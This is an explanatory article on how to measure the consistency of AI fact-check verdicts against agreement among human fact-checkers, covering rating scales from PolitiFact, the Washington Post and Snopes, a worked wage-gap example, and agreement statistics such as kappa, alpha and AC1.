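# Measuring the consistency of AI truth verdicts against agreement among human fact-checkers

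## What a truth verdict is and what it means to be consistent

A truth verdict is the label, such as True or Mostly False, that a checker gives to a factual claim after looking at the evidence. The website Snopes began debunking online rumours in 1995, and in the following decade journalists began to specialise in checking politicians' statements. *Fact-Checking as Idea and Practice in Journalism* (Graves and Amazeen, 2019) cites a census that found 149 nonpartisan fact-checking operations in 53 countries by February 2018. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now also give verdicts to anyone who asks whether a claim is true.

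A model asked about the same claim twice may give two different verdicts. Sometimes this is a defect, but human fact-checkers also disagree with one another, and occasionally with their own earlier rulings, so it makes sense to compare the variation in a model's verdicts with the variation in theirs. The comparison takes some care because "consistent" can mean several things, and a checker can be consistent in one sense but not in another.

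### From claim to published verdict

Fact-checkers start by choosing a claim. PolitiFact, an American outlet that belongs to the nonprofit Poynter Institute, looks for statements that are verifiable, significant and likely to spread, and it does not check opinions. PolitiFact's *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter* describes the next steps. A reporter contacts the speaker, reads what other fact-checkers have found, searches databases, consults experts and looks for original documents. The reporter then suggests a rating and settles on one with an editor, who takes the piece to two more editors. The group discusses whether the statement is literally true, whether it can be read another way, whether the speaker has given evidence for it, and how PolitiFact has rated similar statements before. The three editors then vote, and a rating needs at least two votes.

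The media scholar Lucas Graves sat in on 25 of these meetings. According to Ballotpedia's *The methodologies of fact-checking*, he found that the editors strongly preferred unanimity and usually reached it, often in 10 to 15 minutes. Some meetings ran for hours, and once PolitiFact had to replace a panelist who could not decide. Readers see only the final label, so they cannot tell how much the editors disagreed at the start. Unanimity after a discussion is also poor evidence of how often three editors working alone would have picked the same rating.

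The Washington Post's Fact Checker column depended much more on one person, Glenn Kessler. By his own count, he wrote more than three thousand fact-checks in 27 years at the paper before taking a buyout in 2025 (Columbia Journalism Review, *Glenn Kessler Believes Fact-Checkers Are Getting Easier to Ignore*, 2025). Kessler told Graves that he was reasonably confident in his own judgments and preferred not to consult subject experts. Still, both the column and PolitiFact put the burden of proof on the speaker, so an unsupported claim can earn a poor rating even if nobody has shown it to be false.

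Outlets also read each other's work. PolitiFact's reporters routinely review earlier fact-checks, so two outlets that reach the same verdict have not always done so independently.

### The main scales

PolitiFact has six ratings. The Washington Post rated claims in Pinocchios. Its *About The Fact Checker* gives rough equivalents for three of these ratings: One Pinocchio is "mostly true", Two is similar to "half true" and Three is roughly "mostly false". The matches at the two ends of the table are approximate.

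| PolitiFact rating | Meaning | Nearest Post rating |
|---|---|---|
| True | Accurate, with nothing significant missing | Geppetto Checkmark |
| Mostly True | Accurate, but needs clarification or more information | One Pinocchio |
| Half True | Partly accurate, but omits important details or context | Two Pinocchios |
| Mostly False | Has an element of truth, but ignores critical facts | Three Pinocchios |
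| False | Not accurate | Four Pinocchios |
| Pants on Fire | Not accurate, and ridiculous | Four Pinocchios |

The Post tended to keep its Checkmark for claims that were unexpectedly true, so an unsurprising true statement might get no mark. The Post's guide also describes the line between Two and Three Pinocchios as a bit fuzzy, which matters when counting disagreements. Poynter (2017) described a study that cut the PolitiFact and Post scales in half, treating Half True and Two Pinocchios or better as one verdict and everything below as the opposite one. In four cases PolitiFact said Mostly False and the Post gave Two Pinocchios, and the study counted these neighbouring ratings as contradictions.

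A Pinocchio count reflects more than the truth of a sentence. The Post judged prepared text more harshly than remarks in a live interview and made allowances for speakers who admitted an error. Ballotpedia also quotes a rule that repeating a debunked statistic could raise the rating over time. Two people could therefore say the same words and receive different ratings without the Post being inconsistent, but a model given only the words cannot apply these rules.

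Snopes uses a wider set of labels. Snopes' *Fact Check Ratings* explains that a one-word assessment of a nuanced topic can mislead, and that each rating applies to the specific wording of the claim printed at the top of the article. Its middle label is Mixture, for claims with significant elements of both truth and falsity. Ibrahim (2022) used it in *Was Biden a 'Full Professor' at the University of Pennsylvania?*. Half True, Mixture and Two Pinocchios can all be grouped as Mixed, though their definitions differ in detail. Labels with the same name can also be defined differently. At Snopes, Mostly False means that the main elements of a claim are demonstrably false, while some side details may be accurate. LaCapria (2018) gave a rumour this rating in *Was a Russian Woman 'Embalmed Alive' with a 'Formalin Drip'?*. PolitiFact's Mostly False can apply to a statement built around a correct number,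 if the speaker has left out what the number measures.

Some Snopes labels do not fall on a scale from true to false, so it is hard to say how many steps separate Outdated from Mostly True, for example. Susca (2023), assessing the site for the International Fact-Checking Network, mentioned Misattributed and Unproven. AllSides, a company that rates media for political bias, also lists Miscaptioned and Outdated.

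FactCheck.org, a project of the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, gives no ratings. Its former director Brooks Jackson argued that there is "no agreed method for determining the precise degree of mendacity" in statements that are neither clearly true nor provably false. A guide from Poynter points out, however, that having to assign a rating forces the reporter to reach a conclusion. Prose verdicts also make agreement harder to measure, because someone must first translate them into labels, and people can differ on which label fits.

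### How a language model produces a verdict

A language model generates a verdict the same way it generates any other text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software running it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities.

An AI truth verdict begins with a prompt containing the claim, a question about whether it is true, and perhaps a list of permitted labels with definitions. If the model has web search, it writes queries, and text from the pages it finds is added to the prompt. Many current models then write out their reasoning, splitting the claim into parts and checking each against the evidence, before giving a label.

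A run is one fresh request of this kind. Two runs of an identical prompt can differ by a single word early in the reasoning, and that difference may change everything after it, including the label. The search engine may also return different pages the second time. Developers can set the software to always choose the most probable token, which removes much of the variation but not always all of it.

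The prompt can also cause verdicts to vary. If it uses labels such as "Mostly True" or "Mixed" without defining them, the boundary between them depends on patterns the model learned from its training text, which come from several outlets with different scales. A chatbot also doesn't contact the speaker or submit its draft to three editors. A developer can approximate a panel by sending the prompt several times and taking a majority vote, but an ordinary user gets the result of one run.

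### One claim and five questions

In his January 2014 State of the Union address, President Barack Obama said that women "make 77 cents for every dollar a man earns." The figure came from the U.S. Census Bureau, which had compared the 2012 earnings of all women and all men working full-time, year-round. Jacobson (2014), in *Barack Obama, in State of the Union, says women make 77 cents*, rated the claim Mostly True for PolitiFact. The number was credible but needed caveats. Another federal agency put the ratio at 82 percent for weekly earnings and 86 percent for hourly pay, and none of these figures compares people in the same job.

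Suppose that someone now submits this claim to a language model, dated to January 2014 so that the model knows which year's figures apply.

Self-consistency is how often a model gives the same verdict when asked about the same claim again. If a user sends the same prompt ten times and gets Mostly True seven times and Mixed three times, the model's self-consistency is imperfect. (Machine-learning researchers also use the term for a separate method, voting over several runs.) The human counterpart is intra-rater agreement, which is how well a rater's verdicts match their own earlier verdicts on the same claims. Fact-checking outlets rarely produce independent repeat verdicts, because a newsroom that recognizes a claim looks up its earlier verdict.

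Hartmann, Gault and Hegewisch, of the Institute for Women's Policy Research, noted that the Post's Kessler gave Obama's use of the 77-cent figure one Pinocchio in the 2012 campaign and two in April 2014. They thought he should have lowered the rating to zero. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that Kessler was inconsistent, because Obama had kept repeating the figure and the Post's rule on repetition may account for the extra Pinocchio. A proper test of intra-rater agreement would hold the claim and the rules fixed.

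**Does the verdict stay the same when the claim is reworded?** The user tries "For each dollar that men earn, women earn 77 cents." The meaning is the same, so the verdict should be too. Paraphrase consistency is how often a model gives the same verdict to claims that mean the same thing. It is hard to decide which claims do. In 2012 an Obama campaign advertisement said that women were "paid 77 cents on the dollar for doing the same work as men". Jacobson (2012), in *Barack Obama ad says women are paid “77 cents on the dollar”*, rated that version Mostly False. The two sentences share a number and most of their words, but "for doing the same work" turns a statement about the whole workforce into one about equal jobs. A model that gave both sentences the same verdict would miss that difference. Sanders (2015), in *PolitiFact Sheet*, says that slight differences in wording can drastically change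 the accuracy of a claim about the wage gap.

Fact-checking outlets do not routinely test their editors for paraphrase consistency. They choose one wording of a claim and rate only that. PolitiFact compares a claim with similar past statements, which encourages consistency but does not measure it.

The 2014 address also shows that a checker sometimes has to decide what the claim is. Two sentences after the statistic, Obama said that women deserve equal pay for equal work. PolitiFact's staff struggled over whether this made the 77-cent statistic a claim about equal work, and decided that the later sentence was a separate aspiration. If they had decided otherwise, the rating might well have been lower, even though the facts in the article would have been the same.

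**Do different models agree?** The user puts the claim to a second model, which answers Mixed. Agreement between different raters on the same claims is called inter-rater agreement. Its human counterpart is agreement between outlets, or between people who rate the same claims separately. PolitiFact rated the 77-cent statistic Mostly True in January 2014, one step above the Two Pinocchios the Post gave it that April. Graves and Amazeen report that scholars have reached very different conclusions about how common such gaps are, depending on which claims they examined and how they matched up the rating systems.

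Agreement between models also needs some caution, because two models may have learned from much the same text, and with web search both may find PolitiFact's article and copy its rating. PolitiFact can be influenced by other fact-checks too, since Jacobson lists the Post's fact-check of the same address among the sources for his ruling.

**Does the model match fact-checkers?** This is also inter-rater agreement, with a person or an outlet as one of the raters. The answer depends on whom the model has to match. On the 77-cent claim, a verdict of Mixed disagrees with PolitiFact but fits the Post's rating fairly well. The natural human comparison is how often one outlet matches another, since it would be odd to demand that a model agree with PolitiFact more often than other professionals do. Researchers can report the result as a simple percentage or use kappa or alpha, which account for chance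 agreement. Which human figure to compare with which model figure is a separate question.

A verdict is accurate if it agrees with the truth, but there is no complete set of correct answers against which to check people or models. Part of the 77-cent claim has a definite answer, because the Census Bureau either reported that ratio or did not. Whether the missing context makes the claim Mostly True or Mixed is a judgment, and Adair (2013), in *Principles of PolitiFact*, accepts that reasonable people can reach different conclusions about a claim. Most tests deal with this by treating a fact-checker's published verdict as the correct one. This is sensible for plain falsehoods but less so in the middle of the scale, where a model's "error" may be a defensible difference of opinion.

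### Consistent and wrong, changed and right

Suppose a model labels the 2012 advertisement's claim about "the same work" True in ten runs out of ten, and True again for five careful rewordings. Its self-consistency and paraphrase consistency on this claim are perfect, but its verdict is wrong. The Census figure compares all full-time workers, whatever their jobs, and Jackson (2012), in *Obama's 77-Cent Exaggeration*, called the President "flatly wrong" to apply it to the same work. A second model that returns Mostly False in seven runs and False in three would score worse on self-consistency, but every run would give the user a much better idea of the truth. A program that prints "False" for every claim would be perfectly consistent, and its accuracy would equal the share of submitted claims that are false.

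Changing a verdict can be the right response to new evidence. The Center for American Progress' *Amid Rising Costs, the Gender Wage Gap Deepens Affordability Challenges for Women* puts the ratio for full-time, year-round workers at 84 cents in 2025. Someone who says today that women make 77 cents on the dollar is using an old number, and a checker who called the sentence Mostly True in 2014 would have good reason to rate it lower now. The rating of Obama's sentence need not change, because PolitiFact bases its rulings on when a statement was made and what information was available then. Outlets also have good reason to change a verdict they got wrong, and Adair says that PolitiFact reconvenes its three-editor panel when it finds a significant mistake.

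So a test of self-consistency has to distinguish inconsistent verdicts from verdicts that changed because the model had newer information. The usual precautions are to state the claim's date in the prompt, do the runs close together and, if the model uses web search, give every run the same pages. Without a date, a model that answers only from its training text might keep rating the 77-cent figure true for years after it stopped being true, and its verdicts would appear consistent.

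## How agreement is measured

Suppose two checkers give verdicts on the same 100 claims and match on 90 of them. If nearly all the claims are false, two people who barely read them could match as often by answering False every time. Statisticians have proposed dozens of measures that try to allow for this. Hayes and Krippendorff's *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (2007) mentions a comparison of 43 measures for unordered labels alone.

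According to *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024), researchers in communication mostly use Krippendorff's α to measure agreement, while those in other fields mostly use Cohen's κ. The choice of measure can change the conclusion. The same paper cites work by ten Hove and colleagues in which 20 measures gave significantly different results on the same data.

The same formulas apply whether the raters are people, outlets, models or separate runs of one model. They all assume that the raters worked independently. PolitiFact's three editors aren't independent, because they vote after a discussion, and outlets that read each other's fact-checks are only partly independent.

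### Percent agreement and Cohen's κ

Percent agreement is the share of claims on which two raters give the same verdict. It is also the chance that they agree on a claim picked at random from the set.

The weakness of percent agreement is that it depends on how many labels the raters can choose from. Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* points out that two raters choosing at random will match half the time with two labels, but only a third of the time with three. Merging labels can also turn a mismatch into a match, but it can't turn a match into a mismatch. Given the same judgments, a study that merges PolitiFact's six ratings into two will therefore report at least as much agreement as one that keeps all six.

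The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction for chance agreement in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (1960). It compares the observed agreement, A, with E, the agreement expected if the verdicts had nothing to do with the claims. Suppose one rater answers False on 60% of claims and the other on 50%, and both answer True on the rest. If neither considers what the claims say, both will answer False on 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of them and True on 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, so E is 0.5. In general, E is the sum of these products over all the labels.

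The raters could have beaten chance by at most 1 − E, and they actually beat it by A − E. Kappa is the ratio of the two:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

The agreement statistic κ is 1 when raters always agree, 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that. The political scientist Chloe Lim used κ to compare two fact-checking outlets.

An older measure, William Scott's π from 1955, has the same form but a different E, because Scott pooled both raters' verdicts and assumed that each rater would draw from that pool. κ and π are usually close. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, two raters match on 70 of 100 items. One uses the first label 40 times and the other uses it 30 times, which gives a κ of 0.348 and a π of 0.341.

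Hayes and Krippendorff object to κ because it can be higher when one rater is systematically harsher than the other, even though that harshness is a kind of disagreement. Artstein and Poesio think the problem is less serious than it sounds. In their view, the choice between κ and a coefficient that pools the raters' verdicts depends on whether "chance" should mean a chance match between these two particular raters or between any two raters of the same kind. On that reasoning, κ suits a comparison of PolitiFact with one named model, and pooling suits repeated runs of one model, because those runs don't differ systematically.

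### Near misses

Ordinary κ makes no distinction between a True–False mismatch and a True–Mostly True mismatch. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, dealt with this by giving each pair of labels a weight, which is 0 for a match and grows with the seriousness of the mismatch. The formula then compares disagreement instead of agreement:

weighted κ = 1 − (average weight observed) / (average weight expected by chance)

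Two raters might each label 100 claims True, Mixed or False. They agree on 80 of them (50 False, 15 Mixed and 15 True) and differ on the other 20. Those 20 mismatches could all be between neighbouring labels, with 10 False–Mixed and 10 Mixed–True, or they could all be between False and True. In both cases, neither rater is harsher overall.

| | All mismatches one step apart | All mismatches two steps apart |
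|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 80% | 80% |
| κ | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Weighted κ, weights 0.5 and 1 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Weighted κ, weights 0.25 and 1 | 0.84 | 0.45 |

Percent agreement and ordinary κ barely distinguish a pair of raters who differ slightly from a pair who contradict each other. Weighted κ separates them clearly, but the size of the gap depends on the weights, which the data don't determine. The last row uses squared distances, so a one-step mismatch counts a quarter as much as a two-step one. Artstein and Poesio favour weighted measures for many tasks but warn that they make the resulting number even harder to interpret. A study that reports a weighted κ should give its weights and state how it treated labels outside the scale, such as Outdated.

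### Three or more raters

With three raters, some claims will have two matching verdicts and one that differs, so it's no longer obvious what counts as agreement. The statistician Joseph Fleiss settled this in 1971, in *Measuring Nominal Scale Agreement Among Many Raters*, by counting pairs. If three runs give False, False and True, they form three pairs, one of which matches, so agreement on that claim is one third. For a claim with m verdicts, of which n fall under a given label, the formula is:

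pairwise agreement on a claim = sum over labels of n(n − 1), divided by m(m − 1)

Observed agreement, A, is the average agreement over all claims. To get chance agreement, E, Fleiss pooled everyone's verdicts, squared each label's share of the pool and added the squares. Putting these values of A and E into Cohen's formula gives Fleiss' κ. The name has caused much confusion because the measure extends Scott's π, not Cohen's κ.

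Another measure is the unanimity rate, which is how often all the raters agree. It is easy to explain but unsafe to compare across studies, because it depends on the number of raters. Suppose that each run of a model independently returns False with probability 0.9 and True otherwise. Two runs match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, but five runs are unanimous with probability 0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.59.

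| Runs per claim | Pairwise agreement | Unanimity rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 82% |
| 3 | 82% | 73% |
| 5 | 82% | 59% |
| 10 | 82% | 35% |

The model is the same in every row, but a researcher who ran it ten times and reported 35% would seem to have found a far less consistent model than a researcher who ran it twice. Comparing the unanimity of five models with the match rate of two outlets can lead to the same mistake.

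If a study gives only a unanimity rate, readers can sometimes work out pairwise agreement from it, at least roughly. With two labels and three verdicts per claim, any split leaves one matching pair out of three, so pairwise agreement is the unanimity rate plus a third of the remainder. A unanimity rate of 73% gives 73% + 9% = 82%. With five verdicts, a four-to-one split leaves six matching pairs out of ten and a three-to-two split leaves four, so a unanimity rate of 59% puts pairwise agreement between 75% and 84%. With more labels, the lower limit drops because the five verdicts can split further, and with five or more labels they can all differ.

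### Krippendorff's α

Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar, built his measure from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average difference between two verdicts on the same claim. Expected disagreement is the average difference between two verdicts drawn from the whole data set, whichever claims they belong to. If verdicts on the same claim differ as much as verdicts on unrelated claims, α is 0. In the nominal version, which ignores the order of the labels, the difference is 0 for a match and 1 for any mismatch.

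Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through an example with four observers, twelve items and five possible values. Seven of the 48 possible ratings are missing, and another is dropped because it is the only rating for its item and can't be paired, which leaves 40. One observer differs from the other three on two items, all four differ on a third, and there is no disagreement on the rest. Observed disagreement is 0.20 and expected disagreement is 0.78, so nominal α is 1 − 0.20/0.78, or about 0.74.

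The ordinal version takes account of the order of the labels. The distance between two labels is the number of ratings that fall between them plus half the ratings given to each of the two, and the formula uses the square of that distance. In Krippendorff's example, the observers used the first three values 9, 13 and 10 times, so the distance from the first to the third is 4.5 + 13 + 5 = 22.5. Ordinal α for the same data is 0.815. For truth verdicts, this means that a disagreement across a frequently used label counts for more than a disagreement across a rarely used one. The distance between the same two labels can therefore differ between sets of claims with different mixtures of verdicts.

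The value of α can differ greatly between the nominal and ordinal versions. Hayes and Krippendorff had five observers rate how newspaper articles portrayed a political challenger's chances, on a four-point scale from sure loser to likely winner. Nominal α was 0.48 and ordinal α was 0.76, because most of the conflicting ratings were only one step apart. A published α is therefore nearly impossible to interpret without knowing which version was used.

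For unordered labels and complete data, α and Fleiss' κ are almost equal. In *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016) simulated 81 combinations of sample size, number of raters, number of categories and strength of agreement, and the two measures did not differ considerably in any of them. When ratings are missing, Fleiss' κ can be computed only after discarding every item that lacks a rating, whereas α can use any item with at least two. When Zapf and colleagues deleted half the ratings at random in three of the scenarios, Fleiss' κ was off by more than 20% each time, and α by less than 1%.

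That property is attractive for comparing outlets, since no two of them check the same list of claims. But Zapf and colleagues deleted ratings at random, which is not how outlets choose their claims. If two outlets both tend to cover obvious falsehoods, but cover ambiguous statements only when one happens to interest them, the claims they share will be easier to rate than the rest, and computing α on those shared claims does not correct for this.

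### When most claims are false

Fact-checkers look for statements that seem doubtful, so a collection of checked claims can easily contain far more false ones than true ones. The prevalence of each verdict has a large effect on κ. Here are two pairs of raters, each matching on 90 claims out of 100:

| | Mostly false claims | Balanced claims |
|---|---|---|
| Both answer False | 85 | 45 |
| Both answer True | 5 | 45 |
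| Only the first answers False | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second answers False | 5 | 5 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| κ | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Nominal α | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| AC1 (explained below) | 0.88 | 0.80 |

In the first column, each rater answers False on 90 claims. Chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. In the second column, each rater answers False half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5 and κ = (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

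Medical researchers know that Cohen's κ can change with how common a finding is, even when raters agree equally often. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* compares two sets of results for a pair of rheumatologists reading 46 X-rays for signs of disease progression. They agree on 38 of the 46 in both sets, but κ is 0.63 when they see progression in 37% of cases and lower when they see it in 80%.

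Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti made this problem widely known in a pair of 1990 papers, *High Agreement but Low Kappa*. They recommended reporting agreement for each label separately. Agreement on False is twice the number of joint False verdicts, divided by the total number of False verdicts from both raters. In the first column of the table, that is 170/180, or 94%, while the same calculation for True gives 10/20, or 50%. In the balanced column, both figures are 90%. These are probably the most useful numbers for a reader, because they show that the first pair of raters can hardly be relied on when one of them says that something is true.

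Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, took a different route and replaced the chance term. He argued that raters match by chance only when at least one of them is guessing, and that κ is wrong to treat every verdict as a possible guess. With two labels, a guess will match the other rater's verdict half the time. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet estimated it from how evenly the verdicts are spread. If p is the pooled share of False verdicts, his estimate is 4p(1 − p), which is 1 for an even split and 0 when every verdict is the same. Multiplying by one half gives the chance term:

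E = 2p(1 − p)

Gwet's AC1 has the same form as Cohen's kappa but calculates chance agreement differently. Both equal (A − E) / (1 − E), where A is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected by chance. For AC1 with q labels, E is the sum of p(1 − p) over the labels, divided by q − 1, where p is the average share of claims that the raters give each label. In the example of mostly false claims, the two labels have shares of 0.9 and 0.1, and the observed agreement is 0.90. E is therefore 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.88.

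### Which statistic to trust

Gwet tested his measure, AC1, on simulated data in which 95% of cases belonged to one category. Each rater guessed some of the time and was otherwise correct. When both raters guessed 5% of the time, κ underestimated the true level of agreement by 32% to 39%, and AC1 underestimated it by less than 1%. When one of them guessed 20% of the time, κ was more than 56% too low.

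These results are less decisive than they look because the simulation used the same assumptions as the formula. The simulated raters guessed evenly between two labels and were always right when they weren't guessing. People and language models also make mistakes when they aren't guessing, and their guesses tend to favour one label.

Hayes and Krippendorff argue that a measure of agreement should be zero when the labels have no statistical relationship to the things they describe. AC1 doesn't have that property. Two programs that ignore the claim and print False at random 90% of the time will match on 82% of claims. Their κ will be about 0, which is a fair description of their fact-checking ability, but their AC1 will be (0.82 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.78.

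Gwet's own example of a paradox can also be used to argue against him. Two raters classify 125 people as having or lacking some trait, and they agree on 118 of them, or 94%. Scott's π is −0.03, which Gwet considered absurd, and AC1 is 0.94. But all 118 agreements are on the same category, and each of the other seven people was put in the rare category by only one rater. So the data contain no evidence that these raters can recognise the rare category. If they were sorting claims into true and false, and True were the rare category, a value near zero would be reasonable.

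The two camps are largely answering different questions. Users need pairwise agreement to know whether asking again would produce the same answer, and κ or α to know whether the verdicts track differences between claims. A lopsided set of claims may have too few rare cases to establish the latter. AC1 is harder to recommend for fact-checking because it can reach 0.78 for two programs whose verdicts don't depend on the claim.

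κ values from different sets of claims should be compared only if the sets have a similar mix of verdicts. If fact-checkers reach 0.80 on balanced claims and a model's runs reach 0.44 on mostly false ones, the whole gap may come from prevalence, as it does in the table above. Publishing the full table of verdicts lets readers compute whichever statistic they prefer. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2025) also advises checking the contribution of each category when there are more than two raters.

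### From disagreement to error

These statistics don't measure accuracy, but disagreement sets a minimum on error. If each claim has exactly one correct label, then at least one verdict is wrong whenever two verdicts on a claim differ. If two raters differ on a share d of the claims, their error rates add up to at least d, so their average error rate is at least d/2.

If two raters agree on 90 of 100 claims, at least one of them is wrong on each of the other ten, so their average error rate is at least 5%. Those ten errors could be split between them in any way. One rater might make all ten, or each might make five.

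The bound holds for any number of raters if d is the average over all pairs. The model whose runs match 82% of the time has an average error of at least 9%. Counting the verdicts on each claim gives a higher minimum error. If five runs split three to two, at least two are wrong, which is 40%, whereas the pairwise calculation gives only 30%.

d sets no corresponding maximum on the error rate, since a program that always prints False has a d of 0 however often it is wrong. Artstein and Poesio similarly note that two human observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong.

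The assumption that each claim has one correct label is doubtful in the middle of the scale, as with Obama's 77-cent claim. A more cautious version of the bound would allow up to two neighbouring labels to be correct. Only verdicts two or more steps apart would then prove an error, and d would be the share of claims with such a gap.

### Separating the sources of variation

When two models give different verdicts on a claim, there are at least two possible reasons. They may reliably disagree about that claim, or one of them may have produced an unusual answer that a second run would have reversed. A single verdict from each can't settle which it was. Several runs from each can, by splitting the variation into four parts:

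- The claim part is variation because some claims are truer than others. This is the part a fact-checker is supposed to detect.
- Some raters are harsher than others across the board, which makes up the rater part.
- The rater-by-claim part covers disagreements about particular claims that remain after allowing for harshness. One model may always accept a claim that another always rejects.
- The run-to-run part is what changes when the same rater judges the same claim again.

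Researchers can estimate the variance from each source by scoring each verdict as a number, such as 1 for True and 0 for False, and comparing different kinds of pairs of verdicts. For each kind, half the average squared difference between the two scores equals the sum of the variances from the sources that can differ within the pair.

| Pair of verdicts | Parts that can vary | Mismatches in an invented example |
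|---|---|---|
| Same claim, same rater, different runs | run | 6% |
| Same claim, different raters | rater, rater-by-claim, run | 16% |
| Different claims, same rater | claim, rater-by-claim, run | 44% |
| Different claims, different raters | all four | 45% |

With scores of 0 and 1, the squared difference is 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match, so each sum is half the mismatch rate. The run-to-run part is 0.06/2 = 0.03. Subtracting the third row from the fourth gives the rater part (harshness), 0.005, and subtracting the second row from the fourth gives the claim part, 0.145. Subtracting the rater and run-to-run parts from the second row gives the rater-by-claim part, 0.08 − 0.005 − 0.03 = 0.045. The four parts total 0.225, of which claims account for 64%, rater-by-claim disagreement 20%, run-to-run variation 13% and harshness 2%.

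In this example, running each model more often would help only a little. Averaging five runs would cut the run-to-run part from 0.03 to 0.006, but it would not reduce the larger part, which comes from the models disagreeing about particular claims. If the sizes of the two parts were swapped, repeated runs would remove most of the apparent disagreement between models. The 64% is also approximately the α for single runs of different models.

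Psychologists call this approach generalizability theory. Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, cite a 2007 paper by Petra Bayerl and Karsten Paul that applies it to people labelling text. Gwet, in *Handbook of Inter-Rater Reliability*, complains that researchers often leave raters out of the analysis and attribute most of the variation to the things being rated.

For human fact-checkers, these sources of variation usually can't be fully separated. An outlet publishes only one verdict per claim, so published verdicts don't distinguish rater-by-claim variation from run-to-run variation. When two outlets disagree on a claim, either one might have reached a different verdict if it had checked the claim again from scratch a week later.

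### Confidence intervals

Researchers measure agreement on a sample of claims, and a different sample would give a different figure. They usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method whose intervals contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples.

The bootstrap is the standard method for calculating a confidence interval for an agreement measure. It is important to resample whole claims, each with all of its verdicts. With 100 claims, the computer draws 100 from the list at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some claims appear more than once and others not at all. It then calculates the agreement measure for the new list, including the chance term, and repeats the procedure a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

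Resampling should draw whole claims, with all their verdicts, because verdicts on the same claim are not independent evidence. Ten runs on each of 100 claims produce 4,500 pairs of verdicts, but the sample still has only 100 claims, and 15 unusually confusing ones would affect hundreds of pairs. Any rewordings of a claim should stay with it too.

Krippendorff proposed a bootstrap for α that draws pairs and holds expected disagreement fixed. When Zapf and colleagues tested it in simulations with 100 items, its 95% intervals typically contained the true value only about 60% of the time. Resampling whole items raised coverage close to 95%, most reliably with 200 items. Zapf and colleagues also advise against the traditional formula for Fleiss' κ, which relies on a normal approximation and also did badly. Hayes and Krippendorff used the pairwise bootstrap in their newspaper example, so their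 interval for ordinal α, 0.71 to 0.81, is probably too narrow.

Intervals also help explain the prevalence problem. Gwet's variance formula for κ gives an interval of roughly 0.16 to 0.73 for the two raters with mostly false claims, and 0.68 to 0.92 for the pair with balanced claims. Both pairs judged 100 claims and matched on 90, but in the mostly false set κ depends heavily on the 15 claims that at least one rater called True. The two intervals overlap slightly, which is a good reason not to read too much into the κ of 0.44 for the mostly false set.

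If a model and a group of fact-checkers judged the same claims, the best approach is to calculate both agreement figures on each resampled list and record the difference. These differences give an interval for the gap between the two figures that accounts for the same claims tending to be hard for both.

Resampling claims accounts for uncertainty from the choice of claims, but not from the choice of raters. Gwet (2008) observed in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters* that existing variance formulas also ignored the choice of raters. An interval based on three outlets therefore describes only how those three would agree on other claims. Three outlets are too few to estimate with any confidence how fact-checkers in general would agree.

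### Conventional thresholds

To judge whether a κ of 0.6 is good, people most often use the set of descriptions that the statisticians J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch offered in *The measurement of observer agreement for categorical data* (1977).

| κ | Landis and Koch's description |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0.00 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
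| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect |

*Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged these bands were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guide. Landis and Koch's paper is about statistical methods, which it illustrates with an example from clinical diagnosis.

The descriptions also depend on the statistic. The two raters with mostly false claims have "moderate" agreement by κ and "almost perfect" agreement by AC1. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* reports a similar difference in real data, where one pair of clinicians diagnosing schizoid personality disorder had a κ of 0.565 (moderate) and an AC1 of 0.757 (substantial). Since AC1 has a different zero point, there's no good reason to read it on a scale made for κ.

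Under Krippendorff's stricter convention, researchers can rely on data with an α of at least 0.80 and draw tentative conclusions when α is between 0.667 and 0.80. One test found an α of 0.77 among five models, which would fall in the tentative range. Reidsma and Carletta traced the 0.80 figure to a remark in Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis, the systematic coding of texts by human readers. He had noticed that correlations between two hand-coded variables tended not to be statistically significant when reliability was below 0.8. Carletta helped bring the rule into computational linguistics in 1996, where researchers also applied it to κ and to data that had nothing to do with correlations.

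Reidsma and Carletta then tested whether the rule was useful for machine learning. They created 3,000 artificial examples with known correct labels, added errors to imitate human coders, and trained a neural network on the altered labels. When the errors were random, the network performed well even if the labels had low reliability. When the simulated coder overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and its measured accuracy was too high because the test labels had the same bias. This could happen even with a κ above 0.8.

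The experiment is relevant to truth verdicts because most tests of models use an outlet's published ratings as the answer key. If the outlet leans towards Mostly False in borderline cases, a model with the same tendency will look more accurate than it is, however high the agreement. The direction of the mismatches is therefore worth checking. If a model and an outlet disagree on ten of 100 claims, a model that is harsher in all ten would suggest a systematic lean, while an even split would not. Percent agreement is 90% in both cases, and κ hardly changes.

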